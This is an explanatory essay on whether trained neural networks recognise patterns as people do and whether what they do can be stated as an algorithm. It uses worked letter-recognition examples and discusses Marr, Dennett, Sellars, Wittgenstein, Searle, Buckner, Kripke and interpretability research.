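# Whether AI systems recognise patterns as people do, and whether what they do can be written down as an algorithm

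## Recognising a pattern and following written instructions

Pattern recognition means sorting inputs into kinds by the regularities that members of a kind share, such as recognising that a photograph shows a cat, a scan shows a tumour, or a chess position favours White. People do it all day with little effort. Computers now do it well too, though for most such tasks no programmer has ever written down how. Instead, programmers set up an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes those numbers, example by example, until the outputs are right. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks trained mostly on text.

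People disagree about whether a network that labels photographs as accurately as a person recognises what the person recognises, or reaches the same labels by a different method. They also disagree about whether what a trained network does can be written down as an algorithm. People often say that it follows no algorithm, or none that anybody can state, while researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) try to state one. An example small enough to work through by hand makes both arguments easier to follow.

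### A T and an L

Take a grid of nine squares, each dark or light, that shows one of two letters.

```
  T          L        numbering
# # #      # . .      1 2 3
. # .      # . .      4 5 6
. # .      # # #      7 8 9
```

A programmer can tell T from L with one line of code: if square 3 is dark, output T; otherwise, output L. This is an explicit algorithm, a finite list of steps, stated in advance, that a person wrote or could follow. It makes no mistakes on clean letters.

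An artificial neuron does the same job by arithmetic. Each square supplies an input, 1 if dark and 0 if light. The neuron multiplies each input by a number, the weight for that square, and adds up the products. If the total exceeds a threshold, here 0, the output is T; otherwise it is L. The weights all start at 0, and a training rule, not a person, changes them after each mistake. If the neuron mistakes a T for an L, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every dark square in that image; if it mistakes an L for a T, the rule subtracts 1 instead.

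The T comes first. All the weights are 0, so the total is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, and the output is L. This is wrong, so the weights of squares 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 each increase by 1. The L comes next. Two of its dark squares, 1 and 8, now have a weight of 1, so the total is 2 and the output is T. This is also wrong, so the weights of squares 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 each decrease by 1.

| Weight of square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
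|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the L | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The T now gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the L gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −3. Both outputs are right, so training stops. Engineers built machines much like this around 1960, with sixteen switches for the squares and a knob for each weight.

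The written rule and the trained neuron give the same output for each intact letter, but different outputs when square 3 is changed. If square 3 of the T is erased, the rule outputs L, but the neuron's total is still 2, so it still outputs T. If square 3 of the L is darkened, the rule outputs T, but the neuron's total is −2, so it still outputs L.

The finished weights are easy to read here. The weights for squares 1 and 8, which belong to both letters, and square 6, which belongs to neither, have all ended at 0. The neuron therefore counts the dark squares among 2, 3 and 5, subtracts the number of dark squares among 4, 7 and 9, and outputs T if the result is greater than 0. This description is complete, although nobody wrote it before training. The neuron is a learned system, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted on examples and not on written rules for the task.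 A learned system can therefore have a plain description, but finding one becomes difficult as the system gets larger.

### Layers and features

A single neuron cannot distinguish the T from the L if the letters may also appear in negative, light on a dark ground. A letter and its negative together darken every square exactly once, so their two totals always add up to the sum of all nine weights. That sum must be more than twice the threshold if both versions of the T are to exceed the threshold, but no more than twice the threshold if both versions of the L are to stay at or below it. No choice of weights and threshold can meet both conditions.

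Three neurons in two layers can do this. The two neurons in the first layer each output 1 if their total exceeds a threshold and 0 if not. One has a weight of +1 for each square that is dark in the dark T, −1 for every other square, and a threshold of 4. The dark T scores 5, and none of the other three images scores above 2. The other neuron has a weight of +1 for each of the four squares that are dark in the negative T, −1 for the rest, and a threshold of 3. Only the negative T, which scores 4, exceeds that threshold. The final neuron adds the two outputs and classifies the image as a T if the sum is above 0.

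The two neurons that read the grid form one layer, and the final neuron, which reads only their outputs, forms the next. A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network responds to. Here, each neuron in the first layer responds to one feature, either a dark T or a light one. Networks for photographs have many more layers, with far more neurons in each. Features near the input tend to be simple, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine them.

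Networks of that size are trained with a more general version of the correction above. Their neurons output graded numbers instead of only 0 or 1, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the result. For each batch of examples, the procedure measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. The programmer decides how many layers there are, which examples to use and how to measure error, but doesn't have to specify what a cat looks like.

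Training produces a list of numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the solutions that such networks learn as billions of weighted connections, and concludes that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand. The letter neuron had only nine weights, which could be described in one sentence. A printout of several billion weights would be just as complete a description, but no reader could use it to predict the label of the next photograph.

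### Why nobody wrote the rules

Programmers turned to examples because they did not know what instructions to write for tasks such as recognising a cat. The rule for the T works because a T always darkens square 3, but no square is dark in every picture of a cat. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025), the code would have to identify some quality that countless cats share across different backgrounds and camera angles.

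People recognise cats and one another easily, but asking them how they do it yields little. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi had already explained why. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and a few years later he put it in the better-known form that we can know more than we can tell. Faces were among his examples. Any description we can give of an acquaintance will fit millions of other people, yet we could pick him out from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, with sets of eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness chose the nearest matches to make a composite picture. That picture was only one clue among others. Even real photographs were not always enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures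 of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of Gold walking about.

Knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge, and philosophers still disagree about what it consists of. Polanyi accepted that its details could be discovered, since motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and someone may work out how a cyclist keeps his balance. But the cyclist could ride before anyone worked this out, and he can keep riding even if his own idea of how he does it is entirely wrong. Psychologists have since studied this kind of error in experiments.

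To write a program by hand, a programmer has to know the steps, and the people who could recognise faces could not state them. Economists now call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Training gets round it because it requires labelled faces but no account of how to label them. People acquire such skills in a similar way. Polanyi pointed out that a medical student cannot learn diagnosis from a textbook's list of symptoms alone and has to practise on cases under a teacher. The finished network can do the task, but there is still no written account of how it is done.

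### What "no algorithm" can mean

A neural network does follow an algorithm in the literal sense. To label a photograph, a trained network runs through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. A person with a pencil and an enormous amount of time could carry out the same sequence and arrive at the same label. The procedure used to train the network is also an algorithm, and people wrote it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) contrasts earlier studies, in which "the algorithm" meant the training procedure, with newer work on the algorithms that training produces inside the network.

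We may lack an account that describes the task in terms of ears and outlines rather than only products and sums. The usual tool for making this distinction precise comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT. In his book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

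| Level | Question | Cash register | T or L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the device compute, and why? | Addition, which fits how we expect prices to combine | The letter that a grid shows |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and on what representation? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Check square 3, or add up nine weighted inputs |
| Implementation | In what physical device? | Gears, or wires and transistors | Switches and knobs, or a laptop |

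The "why" at the top level explains why a cash register should add prices. A shopper expects that buying nothing costs nothing, that the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and that returning an item cancels its price. Marr observed that these conditions together define addition, so a register that multiplied would be computing the wrong thing however well it worked. The levels are only loosely connected, because several algorithms can perform the same computation and one algorithm can run on very different hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand.

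It is not obvious whether a large network's arithmetic belongs to its algorithm or to its implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines the algorithmic level as the series of computations that can achieve the system's function. Taken literally, that includes the full list of multiplications, so every network has an algorithm that can be written down. Ku and colleagues instead put artificial neurons and their connections at the level of implementation, alongside the cells of a brain, and keep the algorithmic level for the representations and processes that those parts carry out. Their usage fits the dispute better. In the letter task, the weighted sum can count as the algorithm because each weight belongs to a square we can point to. When a network uses billions of weights to recognise cats, a single multiplication has almost no discernible connection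 to that task.

On that usage, people know a good deal about the top level of a neural network because they set its training objective, though they know less about what it computes on inputs unlike its training examples. Anyone who has the weights knows the bottom level exactly. The gap is at the middle level. Saying that a network follows no algorithm anyone can state means that nobody can describe this level briefly enough for a person to grasp the description and use it to predict the network's answers.

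In some cases there may be no short description to find. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided problems along these lines. Some have what he called a Type 1 theory, which states cleanly what the system computes and why, separately from any algorithm. Others have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding as an example. Only a few of the many forces on the chain matter at any given moment, but those few keep changing, so a theory that leaves any out will fail. He suspected that separating a figure from its background might be similar, a mixture of several problems with no single principle behind them.

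Marr treated this as a spectrum, and he warned that failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists. A large, clumsy program that works may still have a simple theory underlying it. He was writing about problems and hand-built programs, but the warning also applies to trained networks. A network whose weights show no obvious pattern may have a short description that nobody has found yet, as a much larger version of the letter neuron would, or it may have no short description, like the protein.

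### Three separate questions

Comparisons between people and machines conflate three questions that Marr's scheme separates: whether both give the same answers, whether both use the same process, and whether anyone can write the process down.

The rule and the neuron gave matching answers on clean letters but worked differently, so matching answers are weak evidence of a matching process. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, provides a less artificial example. In tests that Ku and colleagues describe, it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. Someone who saw only the lists of 30 would have thought it could count reliably. But a person who counts one by one does not do much worse at 29 than at 30, so GPT-4 was not counting that way.

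Errors are often the better clue to which algorithm a system uses, because different algorithms, Marr wrote, tend to fail in radically different ways when conditions get hard. Evidence from human perception persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, which matches the two eyes' images, but they did not change their theory of what the brain computes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for human thought in general, arguing that a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem people solve, while the mechanism that solves it is closer to a neural network and only approximates the rules.

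Two systems can also follow the same process and get different answers. In Marr's example, a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register. If she misreads a 7 as a 1, her total will differ from the register's even though she follows the same steps.

Being able to state a process is different from using it. Two friends who spot the same colleague across a street very likely recognise the colleague in much the same way, since both have human eyes and brains, but neither can say how. Exhaustive search, which Marr mentions as a method that solves chess in principle, can be stated in one sentence, yet no human player has ever chosen an opening move that way. The method is to follow every possible line of play to its end and choose a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent.

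## What counts as discerning a pattern

The letter example doesn't settle whether the neuron recognises a T or merely reacts to one. Philosophers have drawn that line in very different places, and every account runs into awkward cases. Recognition should probably include a dog knowing its owner, a baby knowing its mother, and an expert being right without being able to explain why, but not a thermostat turning on the heating when the room gets cold. Whether a trained network recognises patterns depends on the account.

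### A shorter description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the least demanding account in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. To make each frame, a program filled every row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It then flipped some of the dots at random. Dennett called the underlying pattern "bar code". The first row below is clean, and the second has a tenth of its dots flipped.

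```
##########..........##########..........##########..........##########..........##########
###.######..........#.#####.##....#.....##########..#.....#.######.###.........###.#######
```

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message gives the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. Dennett borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin: a series is random if no description of it is shorter than spelling it out. If a shorter description exists, the series contains a real pattern, even if nobody finds that description.

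The size of the saving depends on the noise and on the code. Identifying one exceptional dot by its number takes about ten bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots. A better code uses the fact that exceptions are rarer than ordinary dots. If the noise flips a share *p* of the dots, the shortest possible message averages −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits per dot.

| Dots flipped | Frames | Expected exceptions | Bits, listing dot numbers | Bits, best code |
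|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | A and C | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | F | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The rule itself adds a few dozen bits to each message. Using plain dot numbers already saves nothing at 10% noise, although anyone can see the bars. The better code still saves a little at 33%. At 50%, the frame looks like random dots and effectively is random, so no code helps.

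A pattern can exist without anyone discerning it. To discern a pattern is to make use of it, which Dennett illustrated with betting. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using the bar code alone and budgets for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he errs only 5% of the time, but his rule takes much more work to apply. Both get rich, so Jones can fairly reply to Brown that the bar code is not an illusion. Astrologers also think they see patterns, but nobody has made money by betting on those patterns. The philosopher James McAllister reads Dennett as separating real patterns from spurious ones by economy of description and by projectability, meaning that the pattern carries over to new cases.

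A trained network passes this test easily. If it labels new photographs better than chance, it is using some regularity in them, though not necessarily the one a person would use. A network that has only memorised a label for each training photograph does not pass, because it has nothing to apply to a new one. Dennett considered a similar case, a code that gives each frame a name, so that the letter F alone could stand for 900 dots. But a general code needs a name for every possible frame, and most of those names would have to be about as long as the frames.

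Experts can count as discerning a pattern even if they cannot explain how they do it. Chess masters can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard. Dennett also allowed for patterns that people cannot see. Rewriting a noisy frame of bars as hexadecimal digits hides the bars from human readers, but another kind of creature might find them obvious.

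It is harder to decide whether a thermostat discerns a pattern. The definition covers what makes a pattern real, but it gives less help with what it takes for a thing, rather than the people who built it, to exploit one. Dennett's best reply is that this comes in degrees, according to how much we gain by treating the thing as a discerner. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Treating a thermostat as a judge of temperature doesn't save much effort, so on this view it is a discerner only to a small degree.

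The account is too loose to settle whether two systems share a process. Dennett made further frames by almost the opposite method. He scattered dots most thickly around the middle of each bar, then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. The result also looks like bar code, except that more edges are one dot out of place. Dennett thought that it could be rational to ignore that difference, but the misplaced edges are the evidence for anyone who wants to know which method made the frame.

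### Knowing what follows

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, demanded much more. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’s Two-Ply Account of Observation*, separates two abilities that Sellars required of an observer. One, a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things, is very common. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a sense it sorts them into two kinds. Land mines and thermostats do the same. A parrot could learn to say "That's red" exactly when a person would.

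The other ability is applying a concept, which for Sellars meant knowing how to use a word in giving and asking for reasons. The person who says "That's red" knows that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that being red rules out being green. She can use the remark as a reason for something else and defend it if challenged. The parrot can do neither, and the noise means nothing to it, although we could use the noise as we use an instrument reading.

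Sellars illustrated the difference with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. He reliably calls green ties green and blue ties blue until the shop gets electric lighting. Then ties he calls green turn out to be blue in daylight. Under the lamps he still feels inclined to say "green", but he learns to say only that the tie looks green, which expresses the inclination without claiming that the tie is green. The parrot could share the inclination, but to hold back for John's reasons it would also need beliefs about lamps, daylight and whether ties change colour when they are taken outside.

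A network that only labels photographs is like the parrot, because it cannot infer "animal" from "cat" or withdraw the label when someone explains that the picture shows a toy. A chatbot that accepts photographs can do both, and it can answer questions about whether a scarlet thing is red. As far as conversation can show, it can work out what follows from a claim. But Brandom finds a further requirement in Sellars, which is endorsement. A person who makes a claim commits herself to it, and others may hold her to that commitment. It is much less clear what it would mean to hold a chatbot to a claim.

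Sellars treated grasping a concept as mastering a word, which means that dogs and babies have no concepts. Brandom accepts this. He grants that animals are sentient and sensitive to their surroundings, but argues that if we count mere sensitivity as knowledge, we overlook what separates an observer from a land mine. A defender of dogs can reply that a dog's behaviour is much richer than a land mine's. When a dog sees its owner pick up the lead, it runs to the door, which looks like knowing, without words, what follows from what it has seen.

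Experts who cannot explain how they recognise a pattern can still count as discerning it, because Brandom treats grasping what follows from a claim as practical know-how. A woman who spots a colleague across the street has to know that if he is here, he is not in Paris, but she does not have to say how she recognised him. She can defend her claim by pointing out that she is usually right about faces.

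### Seeing as, and experience

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a point like the one about the parrot. Someone trained to make one sound on seeing red and another on seeing yellow is not yet describing things by their colours, he argued, though the person might help us to do so. Wittgenstein was also interested in the experience of recognising something, and his main example was the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either a duck's head or a rabbit's.

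A person looking at the duck-rabbit drawing can see a duck and then a rabbit, though the drawing has not changed. An exact copy of what she saw before would match a copy of what she sees after, yet she reports the change as if the drawing had altered. Wittgenstein called this "noticing an aspect" and wrote that the flash of an aspect seems "half visual experience, half thought".

Wittgenstein did not think that ordinary recognition involves seeing something *as* something. A person who has only ever seen the rabbit says that it is a rabbit, not that she is seeing it *as* one, and people at dinner do not see a fork *as* a fork. McGinn, in *Understanding the Duck-Rabbit*, objects that the phrase applies to all seeing. He sees his cat as speckled, and the duck-rabbit differs only in that its aspects alternate. Janette Dinishak distinguishes cases in which a viewer suddenly sees something that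 has no rival aspect, such as the figure in a puzzle picture.

Wittgenstein also imagined people who were blind to aspects. Such a person could pick out the figures that contain a black cross and fetch something that looks like a given object, but would never see a figure switch from one aspect to another. Wittgenstein compared the condition to lacking a musical ear, and he left open whether such a person would miss the likeness between two faces. An image classifier closely resembles this person, in that it sorts well but nothing suggests that a likeness ever strikes it.

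Finding a part of a network whose activity flips between a duck state and a rabbit state would not settle the matter. Wittgenstein considered a similar explanation for people, in which each aspect goes with its own path of eye movements. He answered that this introduces a new, physiological criterion for seeing, which can hide the original problem but not solve it.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that running the right program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, so Searle concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either. In a second version, which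 bears more directly on neural networks, the man operates a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle applied the point to vision. A computer model of vision takes in an array of light and produces a sentence reporting that a car is coming. In a person, the light sets off a series of electrochemical reactions that ends in a conscious experience of the car. The same sentence can report both the model's output and the person's experience, and Searle thought this was why people confused them.

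Critics replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. The critics can respond that the memorised program would be like a second mind in the same head, and that the man would be a poor judge of what it understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* includes a different response, which separates understanding from consciousness. A program might produce understanding without consciousness, while an elaborate robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

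Searle reaches the conclusions most people would want about which things have minds. He credits dogs with mental states because we cannot otherwise make sense of what they do, and because they have eyes and skin like ours. He rejects the suggestion by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. But he says openly that he is asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, as a fact from which any study of the mind must start, so excluding them does not count in favour of his theory.

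Searle (1986), in *Minds Brains and Science*, also doubted that people and computers recognise faces by the same kind of process. He pointed out that a program would need a lot of calculation to work out the shape of a footprint from the pressures on wet sand, though neither the foot nor the sand calculates anything. Human face recognition might be just as automatic. He also argued that computers do not follow rules in the sense that people do. His children learned a rule for parking that told them when to turn the wheel fully right and when to turn it fully left, while Searle just got as close to the kerb as he could. Their movements might have looked identical, but he held that only the children were following the rule, because its meaning helped to cause what they did. Other philosophers doubt that anything determines which rule a person is following either.

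### Abstraction in layers

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Cameron Buckner argued that image-processing networks perform a kind of abstraction that the empiricist philosophers relied on but could not explain. John Locke had written in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other particular kind, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley found this absurd, and asked whether children had to combine countless inconsistencies before they could talk to each other. He and David Hume proposed that we reason about one particular triangle after another and let each stand for the rest. But the mind then needs some way to choose suitable examples and ignore what is peculiar to them, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

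Buckner replaces the magic with what he calls transformational abstraction. A network converts its input, step by step, into formats that are less and less sensitive to nuisance variation, meaning differences such as position or lighting that do not affect what kind of thing is in the picture.

The letter example shows one such step. A dark T appears somewhere on an otherwise blank five-by-five grid. Each of the grid's nine three-by-three blocks has its own copy of the neuron from the earlier two-layer network that outputs 1 only for a dark T. Only the copy directly over the T outputs 1, because every other block has at least one square that doesn't match the pattern. A neuron in the next layer outputs 1 if any of the nine copies does. Its output is the same wherever the T appears, so it stands for a T in no particular place, much as Locke's idea was meant to stand for a triangle of no particular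 shape. The output contains no contradiction, because it does not depict a T.

Engineers call the first operation convolution and the second pooling. Networks that process photographs repeat both over many layers, gradually becoming more tolerant of differences in tilt, size and lighting. Buckner also argued that the process can run in reverse, from the abstract category back to particular examples, as Hume's faculty had to do.

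Buckner's main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go experts often cannot state their strategy as rules, and instead describe positions in terms such as "influence" or "stability". AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with networks trained on earlier play. With the search switched off, the networks still won 85% of their games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games each turn. On Buckner's reading, most of the skill lay in what the networks had abstracted from experience. He later extended the argument to other faculties in a book. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, reports his claim that suitably trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal abilities.

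On this account, animals, infants and experts who cannot explain their judgements all discern patterns, and so do image networks. A thermostat does not, because it has no layers in which to abstract anything. Edmund Husserl's objection to the older empiricists still applies. To group triangles by shape rather than colour, one must already have picked out shape, which abstraction was supposed to explain. Buckner's defenders can reply that a network needs no prior idea of shape, because training strengthens whatever reduces the error. But people supply the labels used to train an image labeller, so they partly choose which likenesses matter. AlphaGo's networks support Buckner better, because the winner of a game of Go does not depend on anyone's labels.

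Buckner's position is closer to Sellars's than it first appears, because he limited his claim. He was explaining how one individual comes to represent a category, and did not claim that networks have concepts in the stricter sense, which requires shared standards of correctness.

### Words and experiments

Much of the disagreement about animals is therefore about words. Brandom and Buckner could both predict everything a dog did and still disagree over whether it recognised its owner. McGinn's disagreement with Wittgenstein over forks is also about words.

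Searle thinks there is a fact about whether anything in the room understands, so his dispute with his critics is not just about words. But he stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no test of its answers could reveal that fact. When critics pointed out that we judge other people by their behaviour too, Searle replied that the issue was what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it. His suggestion about face recognition may also be impossible to test, because in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he held that computation is always an observer's interpretation of a physical process. If so, nothing found in a brain could show whether it recognises faces by computation.

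Experiments could reveal other differences. If a person and a network have each found a different real pattern, as Jones and Brown did, altering the images can show the difference, as changing square 3 did for the rule and the neuron. Buckner's account implies that when an object in a photograph moves or tilts, activity should change less in a network's later layers than in its early ones, and that something similar should happen in the mammalian visual cortex.

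Wittgenstein noted that we can obey an order to see a figure one way or the other. A drawing like the duck-rabbit, which can be seen as either animal, could test whether an AI system can do this too. The duck and the rabbit face in opposite directions, so a system that has really switched should also change its answer about which side the beak or nose is on. A chatbot may have read about the duck-rabbit many times, so the test would need a new drawing.

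The most direct test of what Sellars required is based on John's tie shop. A tester shows a system a tie under a coloured lamp, asks it to name the colour, and then tells it about the lamp. If the system keeps naming the colour with the same confidence, it has the inclination that John shared with the parrot. If it withdraws its answer only for colours that the lamp would distort, it is using what it knows about lamps.

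## What it means for a learned system to follow no statable algorithm

A network that correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs behaves as if it followed a rule, but its answers don't show which one. It might go by the ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) or by the pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). If both features distinguish every cat from every dog in the test, the answers conform to both rules, and the network may be using neither. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes this kind of conformity as the weakest sense in which a system can know a rule.

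In the strongest sense of following a rule, the system contains the rule in writing. An expert system, for example, is a program that answers questions by looking up rules that people have typed in, so anyone with access to the program can read them. A neural network has no such store of rules. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described something between containing a written rule and merely happening to agree with one. He called it tacit knowledge, a term he used more narrowly than Polanyi did.

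### One cause behind many answers

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with only a hundred sentences, each made from one of ten names and one of ten predicates. Every sentence containing *a* is about John, and every sentence containing *F* is about being bald, so *Fa* means that John is bald. One speaker might have learned each of the hundred sentences separately, while another might have learned what each of the ten names and ten predicates means. Both understand every sentence, but they may not be able to explain how.

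If the second speaker comes to believe that *a* stands for Tom, ten sentences change their meaning for her at once, while the first speaker has to relearn them one by one. According to Davies, a system tacitly knows a rule when the answers that the rule groups together have a common cause inside the system.

Davies set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that are alike in meaning must pass through the same internal mechanism. They must also share a physical property that sends them to that mechanism, such as the letter *a* in Evans's language. Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because a network represents a word as a pattern of activity over many neurons, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical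 mark.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. A language model first turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. That similarity may be enough for the model to process two phrases through the same mechanism. Her evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They scrambled a language model's activity until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought "Paris" back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed weights in one of those layers to link the tower with Rome. The model also gave Rome for paraphrases of the sentence, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, only the edited sentence should have changed.

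The edits missed some paraphrases and disturbed some unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other locations worked about as well, so the tracing may not have found where the model stores the fact. An edit strong enough to override the old answer may also have created a common cause that was not there before. To rule this out, researchers would have to disable the original mechanism without inserting a new fact, and check whether all the paraphrases fail together.

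If a system has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, an outsider can state the rule even though the system cannot. But neither Davies nor Budding requires the common cause itself to stand for anything people have a word for.

### Plus and quus

Finite behaviour always fits more than one rule. The best-known illustration comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines quus as the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

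Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs (57 × 57) of whole numbers below 57, counting zero. A test with larger numbers rules out every rival to plus that gives a different answer on that test, but there are always other rivals that differ from plus only for even larger numbers.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus | A variant that departs at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
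| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 100 and 1 | 101 | 5 | 5 |

The woman might say that she learned a procedure: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can ask how she knows that "count" did not mean something equally odd for large heaps. She might say instead that she has always been disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition does not determine which answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's sceptic doubts that there are facts about what words mean. Kripke's own answer appeals to other speakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, we judge that someone means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours.

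Our questions about a network are usually less deep. We have already decided that 125 is the right answer, and we want to know what procedure the network runs and what it will output for numbers it was not trained on. It could realistically be computing quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that networks trained on additions up to a certain number of digits got nearly all of those right, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from the literature often moved the point of collapse further out, but none removed it. People also get long sums wrong, but their errors increase gradually, as one would expect from someone who knows the rule and sometimes slips. A chatbot that passes the sum to a calculator program avoids the problem, but then the calculator does the adding.

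Inspecting a program's steps can reveal a cutoff before anyone tests it. A program for quus must at some point check whether a number has reached 57, which a program for plus doesn't need to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction in their standard for explaining networks. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer.

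Kripke answered this too. A machine's parts can jam or melt, so someone has to decide whether a gear that sticks at 57 belongs to a working quus machine or a broken plus machine. The gear's physical state doesn't determine which. But the machine outputs 5 under either description, and a person who relies on it needs to know only that.

It may be a mistake to expect one true account of what happens inside a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism. They suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps researchers predict what the network will do and intervene on it.

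### Exact only below the concepts

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky raised the problem with "coffee". In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he argued that descriptions of neural networks in terms of concepts are only approximately true, and that only a description of the neurons' activity can be exact. He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws approximate what quantum mechanics describes exactly.

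In an invented example of how this could happen, three neurons respond to the word "coffee". A later neuron doubles the first neuron's output, adds the second's, subtracts the third's, and prompts the word "milk" if the total exceeds 2.1.

| Phrase | First | Second | Third | Total | "Milk"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cup of coffee | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| a pot of coffee | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 | Yes |
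| drinking coffee | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | No |

The rule "coffee leads to milk" is right about two phrases and wrong about the third. We could add an exception, but new phrases will need further exceptions, and we can't work out which ones from the concept of coffee. The arithmetic gets all three right. So if Smolensky is correct, the network still has an exact algorithm, the arithmetic, which doesn't refer to coffee. We have to find out by experiment how much error the rule about coffee leaves, and for some networks it may be very little.

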